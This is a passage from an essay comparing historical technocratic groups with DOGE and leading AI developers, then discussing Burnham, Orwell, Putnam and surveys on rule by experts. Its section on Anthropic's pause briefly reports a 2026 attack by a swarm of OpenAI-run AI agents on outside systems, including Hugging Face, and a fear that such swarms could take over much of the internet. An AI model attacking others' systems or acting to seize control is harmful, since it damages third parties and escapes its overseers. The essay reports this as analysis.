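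DOGE claimed $215 billion in savings. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that $105 billion of this comes from categories such as staff cuts and regulatory savings. DOGE attributed the other $110 billion to cancelled contracts, grants and leases, which *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (GAO, 2026) examines.

DOGE said it calculated a contract's savings by taking the most the government could spend on it and subtracting the money already committed. Suppose an agency has a software contract worth up to $10 million, has committed $3 million and expects to need only $2 million more. If the agency cancels the contract, DOGE would count $7 million in savings, although the agency would have spent only another $2 million. If the agency then hires another firm to do the same work, it may save nothing.

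GAO could match only 27.5 per cent of the claimed contract savings to this method. Another $27.4 billion came from contracts that nobody had terminated. DOGE gave GAO too little information to verify the calculations behind 96 per cent of the grant savings.

GAO also examined 21 defence and health contracts for which DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings, according to The Preamble. It found that agencies had recovered $77.8 million, or about 1 per cent. GAO did not choose these contracts to represent the whole list, so the share recovered from the rest could be higher or lower. Some may also save money later. More than half of the $7.5 billion came from one Air Force contract whose spending limit officials had lowered and can raise again. In another case, an agency recovered about $50 million from a contract for which DOGE had claimed no savings.

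Total federal spending on contracts, grants and leases rose from $1.97 trillion in fiscal year 2024 to $2.04 trillion in 2025, though DOGE did not exist for the first few months of that fiscal year.

### The case for DOGE

Trump won the election after campaigning with Musk on cutting government. Supporters can fairly say that civil servants who delay an elected president's policy have no mandate of their own. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast so that employees could not stall.

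The federal government does waste money. GAO keeps its own list of ways the government could save, and one of them, reclassifying some nuclear waste, could save tens of billions of dollars. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat who requested the savings audit, called DOGE slapdash but agreed that everyone supports rooting out waste, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

The election sets DOGE apart from Technocracy Inc., which wanted to abolish elected office. But Americans had also elected Congress, which funded the humanities grants and wrote the rules for awarding them, and a president's victory does not entitle his staff to ignore those rules. The existence of waste also does not mean that DOGE's staff knew how to find it. ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026) quotes Cavanaugh's deposition, in which he said that cutting the deficit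 mattered more than the income grant holders had lost. The two men conceded that they had not reduced the deficit, according to the network's earlier report on the depositions.

### What checked it, and how fast

Cabinet members resisted within weeks. In February 2025, Musk had federal workers asked to list five things they had done that week, and several agencies, including the FBI, told staff not to reply yet. In early March, Trump told the cabinet that its members, not Musk, would decide on staff cuts. Defence officials also persuaded DOGE not to cancel a $1.7 billion contract for IT support at military hospitals, although DOGE's website continued to list the money as saved. McDonald, the acting head of a small agency, resisted without success.

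Musk was also becoming unpopular. Tesla's deliveries fell by 13 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, and in April a candidate he had spent heavily to support lost a Wisconsin Supreme Court election by about ten points. He left the government at the end of May, close to the 130-day limit for temporary advisers. Within days he attacked Trump's tax and spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies.

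DOGE carried on without Musk for a while. In November 2025 the head of the government's personnel office said it no longer existed as a centralised body. Its temporary organisation expired on 4 July 2026, the date Trump had set at the start, though the renamed technology office remains.

The courts could act within days, but their final rulings took much longer. Nineteen states sued over DOGE's access to the Treasury's payment systems in February 2025, and a judge restricted that access almost at once. The case ended only in September 2026, when a judge dismissed it because DOGE had closed and there was no evidence that it had withheld payments, according to *One of the Original DOGE Court Battles Just Ended* (Moore, 2026), an article on a conservative news site.

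In the humanities case, McMahon froze the cancellations in 2025 but was not yet persuaded that DOGE had exceeded its legal authority. The government had given the court 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. After she ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. In May 2026, thirteen months after the cancellations, she ruled that DOGE's staff had made the decisions without legal authority and had violated the grant holders' constitutional rights.

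A judge blocked DOGE's access to personal data at the Social Security Administration in March 2025, but the Supreme Court allowed it in June while an appeal continued, according to The Independent. The Court ruled without knowing that DOGE staff had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, or that one of them had signed an agreement to share voter data with a political group. The Justice Department admitted both when it corrected the record in January 2026. Government Executive's *DOGE officials face Hatch Act referrals for work with org* (2026) reported that the Social Security Administration had referred two employees for possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts political activity by federal employees. It was still unclear whether the group had received any data, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ admits DOGE may have mishandled Social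 Security data*.

### What lasted

Federal civilian employment fell by more than 200,000 during 2025. DOGE pushed for the cuts, but other officials also ran buyouts and layoffs, so it is hard to say how many of the losses it caused. The government also closed the US Agency for International Development, its main foreign aid agency, that July. A later president could restart the agency's programmes after rebuilding its staff and contracts, but could not undo the deaths that researchers have linked to the cuts in health aid.

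Hager (2025) found in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that several of DOGE's people had moved into permanent jobs at the Social Security Administration after Musk left, including its top technology posts.

In September 2026, GAO reported on six agencies and could not establish the full extent of DOGE's access to their data, partly because agencies withheld records. *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two of the agencies disputed GAO's right to investigate. CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE records* reports that the Court agreed in October to hear the group's case for access to DOGE's own records. As of January 2026, the Social Security Administration did not know what its DOGE team had put on the outside server, or whether the data was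 still there.

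## AI developers in 2025 and 2026: what they claim, what they control and who has checked them

OpenAI made the chatbot that DOGE's staff used on the humanities grants, but government appointees decided what to do with its answers. A company that sells a product many customers need has commercial power, because it can set its prices and terms and sometimes refuse customers. It may also gain influence over policy if officials rely on its advice or politicians want its money. A company would have the rarer capacity to govern if it could impose decisions on people who had not agreed to them, even when courts and police tried to stop it.

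The leading AI developers have the commercial power of very large companies, and their influence over policy has grown quickly. None of them can yet govern, though some forecasters think an AI company could one day overpower a state. But they make decisions about dangerous technology that affect people who have never bought anything from them.

### What the developers say about power

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would benefit everyone. The company pledged to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power" and wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to act in someone else's interest. Humanity cannot sue to enforce such a duty, so in practice two state attorneys general, who supervise charities, later had to act on its behalf.

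OpenAI's founders worried about concentrated power from the start. In a May 2015 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". By September 2017 the founders were negotiating over who would control a new for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", as quoted in Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*.

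Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021, has been unusually direct about the risk from companies like his own. In a January 2026 essay, after discussing the danger from authoritarian governments, he wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves". He pointed out that these companies own large data centres, know better than anyone how to use their models, and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users (Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026). A month later he told a podcast that he was uncomfortable with how power was concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

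OpenAI published a similar warning in April 2026. According to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization*, the company said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could concentrate power in a few companies, and it promised to prevent this by making the technology widely available. Wide access would reduce some of the danger, but subscribers still depend on the company that runs the model, and that company can use a newer one it has not released.

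AI developers claim a right to build the technology, which is unlike Technocracy Inc.'s demand that politicians hand over the continent. Their usual reason is that somebody worse would otherwise build it first. Altman and Musk, who helped found OpenAI, distrusted Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with it about safety, and Musk started xAI in 2023 to compete with OpenAI. The weakness of this reasoning is that every new developer can use it to justify building the technology too. However, it has produced several rivals, each of which limits what the others can do.

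### Money, unreleased models and campaign spending

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to its securities filing of 2 November. It still made an operating loss of $567 million, and it had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. In July 2017, Sutskever thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware, according to emails OpenAI later released.

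These commitments make Anthropic a powerful customer, since chipmakers and data centre builders plan around it. They also make it dependent on very fast growth to pay for what it has ordered. If growth stalls, it will need investors or lenders to cover the difference, which can give them great power over the company, as the Pereires discovered in 1867. Investors are the developers' main sponsors, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing in September to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). If one of the companies failed, its data centres would presumably pass to someone else and keep running, as the Pereires' railways did.

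Developers also know things about their models that outsiders don't, because they test them for months before release. In September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a level of hacking ability that the company classed as "critical", and that only trusted testers would get its strongest capabilities at first. This seems a sensible precaution, but it also meant that OpenAI decided who could use a powerful tool for attacking and defending computers, a kind of decision that governments usually expect to make about weapons.

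AI developers' political spending is small compared with their revenue. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side, Public First Action. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns that much in under three hours. But a few million dollars can matter a great deal in a congressional primary, so developers can buy considerable influence over policy with a small share of their revenue. The industry has funded both sides of the debate over regulation, which makes it harder to treat it as a single political force.

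### OpenAI's board against its staff, November 2023

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and its members had a duty to the mission rather than to investors. In June 2023 Altman, the chief executive, gave this as a reason to trust the company: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board fired him on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and removed Brockman as its chairman (Fortune, 2023). Sutskever, a board member, had voted for the dismissal.

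Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to both men and any employees who wanted to follow them. By Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions, according to Fortune's report on Altman's return (2023). Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

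The staff prevailed because OpenAI was worth very little without them and they had somewhere else to go. They also had a financial interest in the outcome, since they would soon be able to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The board helped them by giving only vague reasons, which left employees no basis for judging whether the directors were right.

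Veblen looked for technicians who would threaten to stop work together and found none. OpenAI's staff made that threat over a weekend, but they did it to make a board that was supposed to represent the public reinstate their chief executive. An AI company's dependence on its staff limits what its executives can do, but it also limits directors and regulators, and the staff may not side with the public.

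OpenAI's employees have had less success when they only gave warnings. In 2026 a swarm of AI agents run by OpenAI attacked outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months earlier, but the company ignored them, according to a New York Times report summarised by Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

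### Musk, two attorneys general and OpenAI's charity

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and sued the company in February 2024, arguing that its close relationship with Microsoft had undermined its original mission of developing open technology for everyone's benefit. OpenAI replied by publishing emails in which Musk pressed the founders to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. He gave less than $45 million, according to Fortune (2024).

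Musk dropped that case in June 2024 and filed a new one in federal court in August. In March 2025 the judge refused to halt OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a more conventional company while the case continued. The case went to trial in spring 2026, and in May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding, so the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises to its donors. Musk was also an awkward defender of the public interest, because he owned a competitor and had once wanted to control OpenAI himself.

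The attorneys general of California and Delaware achieved more. OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring, because state law lets them protect the assets of charities. In late 2024 OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped this part of the plan in May 2025. It completed the restructuring in October, subject to twenty requirements from the attorneys general. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the change, compared the final terms with the earlier ones and found that the nonprofit had kept some powers of control. It also found that the company remains bound by its charter, including a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI. But the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI once OpenAI develops it, according to the same comparison.

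That right was the provision closest to Sutskever's 2017 worry. Even so, the attorneys general show that a state can use ordinary charity law to check a leading AI developer if the developer legally needs the state's consent for something it wants. Most AI companies have never been charities, so this check would not apply to them.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic let the US military use its Claude models on classified networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Pentagon officials wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 they gave the company a deadline to agree, and Amodei refused.

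On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might spy on military systems or sabotage them. The designation threatened to cost Anthropic much more than its own government contracts, because many of its business customers also sell to the Pentagon. That night OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said contained similar limits.

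Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, blocked both Trump's order and the designation while the case continued, because she thought the government was probably punishing the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend another designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law.

Neither side had clearly won by then. The government had shown that it could replace one supplier with another overnight. Anthropic had kept its two limits, and its revenue from April to June was more than double that of the previous quarter. A government that buys only a small part of what a company sells cannot do it much harm by switching suppliers, which may be why officials turned to a harsher measure. That measure might have worked if Lin had not blocked most of it, so Anthropic owed much of its independence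 to a court.

This case should make people who worry about the power of AI companies uncomfortable. The Pentagon argued that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology, which is the usual democratic answer to technocrats. Anthropic, an unelected company, had a veto over military policy, at least where its own product was concerned. But the veto protected citizens from state surveillance, and the Pentagon could still buy from someone else. Refusing to sell is commercial power, though it would look more like governing if Anthropic were the only possible supplier.

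### A "morally binding" commitment, 29 September 2026

Seven months after that order, Amodei was at the White House with Trump and the heads of other AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and whether the models behave as intended, to give their own oversight staff enough authority, to let outsiders assess them, and to have an independent committee of each board review progress. These committees are voluntary, but *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a law journal article on the OpenAI dispute, had discussed making a board committee on safety compulsory for AI start-ups.

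The commitment has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they were so complex, although the companies had just agreed to let independent auditors do roughly that. Trump, the sponsor, was repeating the argument from expertise on the experts' behalf.

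Trump opposes federal legislation on AI safety, and Congress has not agreed on any. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technological progress had made the recommendations of an earlier House task force obsolete. The companies that wanted to avoid a binding law have therefore done so with little effort. Anthropic has not got the legislation that Amodei asked for.

Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. He was writing for the Cato Institute, which generally prefers markets to regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the commitment's terms more critically as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

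Even without new rules, courts are a possible check. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and plaintiffs can collect only what the company can pay.

### Anthropic's self-imposed delay

In September Amodei had argued that AI companies needed to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), were that AI was speeding up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved like a devoted collective that would sacrifice its own members to succeed. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators check whether it kept its promises, with the kind of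 access its employees have.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

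Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary. It set the company back against its competitors, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and six weeks could be half of a three-month lead. It will probably make much less difference to everyone else. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, as does all of its competitors' work.

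In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) said Amodei's proposals were a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small, and that such a slowdown would require an agreement with China. They want developers to pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate that agreement.

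Amodei hopes that restraint will spread. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He writes that other companies become much more interested in a practice after hearing about it from a few candidates. This is believable because the OpenAI staff revolt showed how badly developers need their researchers. But a practice that attracts recruits with little sacrifice should spread more easily than one that means losing six weeks to competitors, and a company that delays voluntarily can end the delay whenever it likes. The outside evaluators can report a broken promise but have no power to halt a training run.

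### The cryptography request

Encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of this encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*.

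The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American government communications and breaks foreign codes, asked the companies to pause this research. It wanted any further work confined to a small team in close contact with the agency, according to a New York Times report described in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). One fear was that China might steal the results. In early December, the NSA publicly urged organisations to switch to newer encryption without those weaknesses.

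On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and that they would move their own systems to the newer encryption by the middle of 2027, years earlier than planned. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they also restricted access to the research. But they announced no pause, and they defended their testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs" (Anthropic, 2026).

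VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had paused. The government clearly got a say over disclosure without any published order or new law. The NSA is part of the department that had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, but the agency and the company had evidently found that they needed each other. Anthropic had discoveries that the agency wanted to contain, and the agency could warn the whole country to change its encryption with more authority than any company.

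According to VandeHei, the NSA also examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" and approves of how officials handled the encryption problem. If he is right, the developers were under more government control in autumn 2026 than the White House commitment suggests.

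The government may well have made good decisions, but outsiders cannot know. The NSA has its own interest in weaknesses that help it read other countries' messages, and a company might prefer a quiet arrangement with officials to a public rule. The agency's prompt public warning is evidence against the more cynical reading. Still, secrecy could easily protect official claims from challenge here, as it did with the atomic bomb.

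### Decisions without consent

Many critics object more to who is making the decisions than to any particular decision. If Amodei is right that badly aligned AI agents could soon seize control of much of the internet, those who would suffer include billions of people who have never used Claude and had no say in whether Anthropic should build it. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said after the White House meeting that the American people bear the consequences of the developers' unsafe decisions. He called for legal liability and regulation. In October 2025 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among many others, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

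Developers can fairly answer that hardly any technology has had to wait for the public's permission. Nobody held a referendum on railways, and the societies that got them mostly benefited. The critics' best evidence against this answer is that several developers consider AI far more dangerous than a railway and have said in public that it could be catastrophic.

Amodei's main reply is that one company, or even one country, cannot give the public a choice by stopping. He believes pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states would then build it first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build the technology, so careful people should be among those building it. He also accepts that "society must have a say", and proposes legislation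 that would require risk assessments and outside testing and limit the pace of development.

This is a serious answer, and most groups that have claimed authority because of their expertise have not asked to be regulated, as Anthropic has. But Anthropic still decides whether to stop, based on evidence that it largely produces itself. Quartz took Amodei's January essay to mean that the prize is so valuable that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. If so, Anthropic can't be trusted to do it either, and its $895 billion in commitments will be much easier to meet if it concludes that AI can be built safely.

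The public would have to have its say mainly through legislators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and wants them to move faster. Congress has so far passed none of the legislation he proposes, and the president thinks the companies are policing themselves very well.

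## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table sets AI developers beside the seven older cases. Their row is provisional, because their story is still going on.

| Case | What did it claim? | What did it hold? | Who sponsored it? | What checked it? | What outlasted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Simonians | That scientists and bankers should direct society | Engineering skill, later bank credit | Bankers, then Napoleon III | Ridicule and desertions, later rival bankers | Railways, a model of banking |
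| Veblen's engineers and Technocracy Inc. | That technicians should replace politicians and prices | Charts and publicity | Columbia University, briefly | Engineers' indifference, Scott's false credentials | Hubbert's work on oil |
| Soviet engineers | A say in planning | Scarce skills | Lenin | Arrests, trials and newly trained replacements | The state planning committee |
| American atomic scientists | A duty to warn and advise | Knowledge of the bomb, fame | The government, for their advisory posts | Secrecy, security clearances, the president | A civilian commission for atomic energy |
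| Chicago-trained economists | That they knew how to run the economy | A ready-made programme | Pinochet | The crash of 1982, later elections | Private pensions, low tariffs |
| Chinese missile scientists | That only a one-child limit would do | Computers and prestige | The party leadership | Very little for decades | The limit itself, until 2015 |
| DOGE | Authority to cut waste for the president | Access to government computer systems | Trump | Cabinet members, courts, Musk's quarrel with Trump | A closed aid agency, a smaller workforce |
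| AI developers | A right to build AI before someone worse does | Models, computing power, money | Investors | Rivals, staff, courts, officials | Not yet known |

### Five patterns and their exceptions

Expertise alone did not win power for any of these groups. The best evidence comes from cases where the experts stayed the same and their sponsor changed. A conservative politician turned down much the same programme from the Chicago Boys that Pinochet later adopted. Soviet engineers knew as much in 1928 as in 1920, but they had lost their sponsor when Lenin died.

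AI developers fit this pattern worst. They earn much of their money from customers, and Anthropic kept growing after the Pentagon dropped it. They still need investors to pay for their data centres, but no single investor can dismiss the whole industry the way Pinochet dismissed his ministers. The pattern is also partly true by definition, because almost any successful group of experts had some backer who could count as a sponsor.

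Experts seldom acted as one body, either. American physicists lobbied for and against the hydrogen bomb, and Chinese population experts proposed three different limits. The Chicago Boys, who shared teachers and a programme, are the clearest exception. Their unity helped them push the reforms through, but it probably also made the promise of a fixed exchange rate harder to abandon. OpenAI's staff were almost as united in November 2023, but only within one company and for a weekend.

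Experts lost their positions when other people could see their failure and act on it. De Castro's team lost power because of the bankruptcies of 1982. Song Jian's group kept its position because nobody could observe the population of 2080, and by the time the damage was plain, a large bureaucracy was defending the policy. Musk missed his savings target by a huge margin, but his legal time limit was almost up anyway, so DOGE is a less certain example than it looks. Being right did not guarantee influence either, since Franck's group forecast the Soviet bomb far better than Groves did and had less influence.

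Governments usually prevailed when they used force, but they seldom needed to use it. Only the Soviet government used it on a large scale, and it accepted a fall in coal production as a result. Canada's ban on Technocracy Inc. is the weakest example of a government prevailing, because the movement outlived the ban and held its big motorcade four years after the government lifted it. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic doesn't show that a company could resist a government whose courts and ministries agreed, because a court was restraining the rest of the government.

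Influence lasted longest where people had built it into rules, institutions or infrastructure, which is unsurprising because such things are made to last. It continued even when the builders were no longer popular or present. Travellers used the Pereires' railways after the brothers had lost their bank, and Chileans kept their pension accounts after voting Pinochet out. DOGE fits this pattern poorly because it built very little. Its longest-lasting effects may come from what the government dismantled, such as the foreign aid agency.

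### Burnham's managers

James Burnham, an American philosopher who had recently given up Marxism, made the best-known general prediction about experts and power. In *The Managerial Revolution* (1941), he argued that capitalism was ending and that managers, rather than workers, would be the next ruling class.

Burnham defined a ruling class as a group that controls access to the means of production, such as factories and mines, and takes a larger share of what they produce. Capitalists had this control through ownership, but Burnham thought ownership and control were separating. He illustrated this with an imaginary car company. Its stockholders only collect dividends. Financiers merge it with other firms or sell its bonds. Executives set prices and look after the profit. The production managers organize the workers, machines and materials that make the cars.

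Burnham thought a car company could do without its stockholders, its financiers and part of what its executives did, but not without its production managers. He argued that as industry became more complicated, owners were leaving managers to run it. Eventually, he predicted, the state would own the main industries and the managers would control the state, which would give them the privileges of owners without personally owning the factories. He dated the start of this change to the First World War and expected it to take about fifty years, perhaps less. He thought the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany had gone furthest, and he saw Roosevelt's New Deal as a primitive version of the same change.

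Burnham thought Veblen had confused managers with engineers, who were "merely highly skilled workers". He also thought Technocracy Inc. had failed partly because it described its ruling class too openly and paid too little attention to how anyone gets power. Both points are persuasive. The heads of AI companies, who coordinate researchers, chips and money, are closer to Burnham's managers and executives than to Veblen's engineers. But Burnham underrated the power of skilled workers who are scarce and can act together. In 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, then agreed to reinstate him after most of the company's employees threatened to quit.

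In a review, Glotzer (1941), a Trotskyist, mocked Burnham for finding a ruling class that did not know it was one. Burnham's answer was that managers had never met to plan a bid for power and did not need to. Early capitalists had not planned one either, but took over trade and production bit by bit while feudal lords still controlled the government. By the same reasoning, AI developers could be dangerous without intending to rule.

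### Orwell's reply

In *The Theory of the Managerial Revolution* (Burnham, 1941), a short version of his book, Burnham complained that nobody had foreseen the great events of the 1930s. In any other science, he wrote, people would conclude that their theories were false or at least inadequate. His own theory did badly by that standard, as Orwell showed when he reviewed its predictions in *Second Thoughts on James Burnham* (May 1946). Burnham had expected Germany to win the war, and to attack and defeat the Soviet Union only after beating Britain. He had also expected Germany and Japan to survive as the centres of two of the world's three super-states.

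Orwell then looked at when Burnham had made each prediction. When German troops were in the suburbs of Moscow, Burnham wrote that the Soviet Union was breaking up. In the winter of 1944, when Soviet troops were advancing fast through eastern Europe, he wrote that it was about to conquer Eurasia. Orwell observed that each time Burnham was predicting "a continuation of the thing that is happening". This is fair to Burnham, who wrote in his book that he was simply predicting that a process already under way would continue to its end.

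Orwell blamed the habit on worship of power, which makes whoever is winning look invincible. That is a guess about motives and much harder to establish than the dates. He also accepted much of Burnham's theory. He agreed that the world had been drifting towards oligarchy for fifty years, and said that Burnham's mistakes did not disprove the general argument. Orwell showed the same habit in that essay when he called capitalism "obviously doomed", a common opinion in 1946 that turned out to be wrong.

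*A Forgotten Founder Of American Conservatism* (The Dish, 2014) defends Burnham by arguing that engineers, planners and managers have led China for decades, much as he described. But Burnham predicted such a change in every advanced economy by the 1960s, so one country half a century later is weak support. Chinese leaders with engineering degrees also owe their positions to the Communist Party.

The theory can accommodate this objection rather too easily, because the article in Partisan Review (1941) counts the managers' "political allies" as part of the ruling class. A country run by party officials can therefore pass for one run by managers. Orwell thought confusing the two was a secondary error because he wanted to know whether oligarchy or democracy would win, but the distinction is central to the question of whether experts can rule. In the Soviet case, the party seems to have ruled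 and promoted engineers who were loyal to it.

Orwell's criticism applies to some arguments about AI. If a developer's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, that doesn't show that it will do so again, or that governments will stand by if it does. Song's group arrived at its figure of 4.26 billion people by similar reasoning. Orwell also criticized Burnham for the opposite mistake of arguing that a society of free and equal people could never exist because none ever had. He replied that the same reasoning would have ruled out aeroplanes in 1900. It would be just as careless to conclude that no technical elite can take power because none has managed it so far.

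### Putnam's test

Burnham assumed that managers would behave as a class. Putnam (1977), in *Elite Transformation in Advanced Industrial Societies*, tested a narrower assumption, that people with technical training think like technocrats. He collected the supposed traits of technocrats, such as distrust of politicians, from earlier writers as hypotheses, though Jańczuk presents them as settled.

In 1970 and 1971 he interviewed roughly a hundred senior civil servants in each of Britain, West Germany and Italy, and compared those trained in natural science or engineering with those trained in social science and those trained in law or the humanities. The natural scientists largely fitted the description. In Germany, 38 per cent of them viewed politics positively, compared with 66 per cent of the law and humanities graduates and 88 per cent of the social scientists. A third of all the German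 officials belonged to a political party, but only one in eleven of the natural scientists did.

British and German social scientists were close to the opposite of technocrats. They liked political work, thought social conflict was real and cared about who got what. When Putnam asked what society they wanted for their grandchildren, 67 per cent of the British social scientists mentioned social justice, compared with 17 per cent of the British natural scientists.

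Putnam's British sample contained only 11 social scientists and his German one only 16. Many of the Germans were Social Democrats whom Willy Brandt's government had brought in to reform the country, so their politics may explain their answers better than their degrees do. The Italian social scientists, most of whom had really studied commerce, did not fit the pattern.

The Chicago Boys are also a problem for Putnam's distinction, since they were economists and about as technocratic as anyone in the table. Putnam partly anticipated this when he speculated that economics was becoming more rigorous and might start to attract people who thought more like natural scientists, though he found no sign of it among his younger officials.

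Putnam's study measured what officials believed, not how much power they had, and those with more technocratic beliefs may even have had less power. Several of the natural scientists told him that they were not much good at politics, and he thought this might make them less of a threat. He also found no evidence that technically trained people usually agree about policy. They may all want rational decisions and still disagree about which decision is rational, which helps to explain why so few of the groups in the table held together.

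### How many people want experts to decide?

Technocracy Inc. never sought votes, so its electoral support is unknown. Surveys suggest that the general idea is popular. Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* (2024) reports that in a 2023 survey of 24 countries, a median of 58 per cent said a system where experts, not elected officials, decide what is best for the country would be a good way to govern. Support was around 80 per cent in Hungary and India and around 40 per cent in Brazil, France and Israel, and it had risen since 2017 in most of the countries.

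Many of the same people must also like democracy, because a median of 77 per cent approved of elected representatives and 70 per cent approved of direct votes on major issues. Respondents could approve of as many systems as they wished. They may also have pictured different kinds of experts. An LSE article (2016) on earlier surveys notes that "unelected experts" could suggest a central banker to one person and a doctor to another.

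A stricter test gives a much lower figure. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Bertsou and Caramani (2020) asked people in nine European countries a set of questions and grouped them by their pattern of answers. To count as technocratic, someone had to value expertise, distrust party politics and think that an elite should lead, and about 12 per cent did. People with populist views also wanted more expertise in politics but distrusted elites, so someone can want more expertise in politics without supporting rule by experts.

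No party had tried to win over this 12 per cent, and a technology executive might not find them easy to recruit. In *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen*, Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam (2026) found such people somewhat to the left of mainstream voters on economics, having expected them to favour free markets. Their survey covered seven western European countries, Australia and the United States, and dates from December 2020, when the pandemic had made experts unusually prominent.

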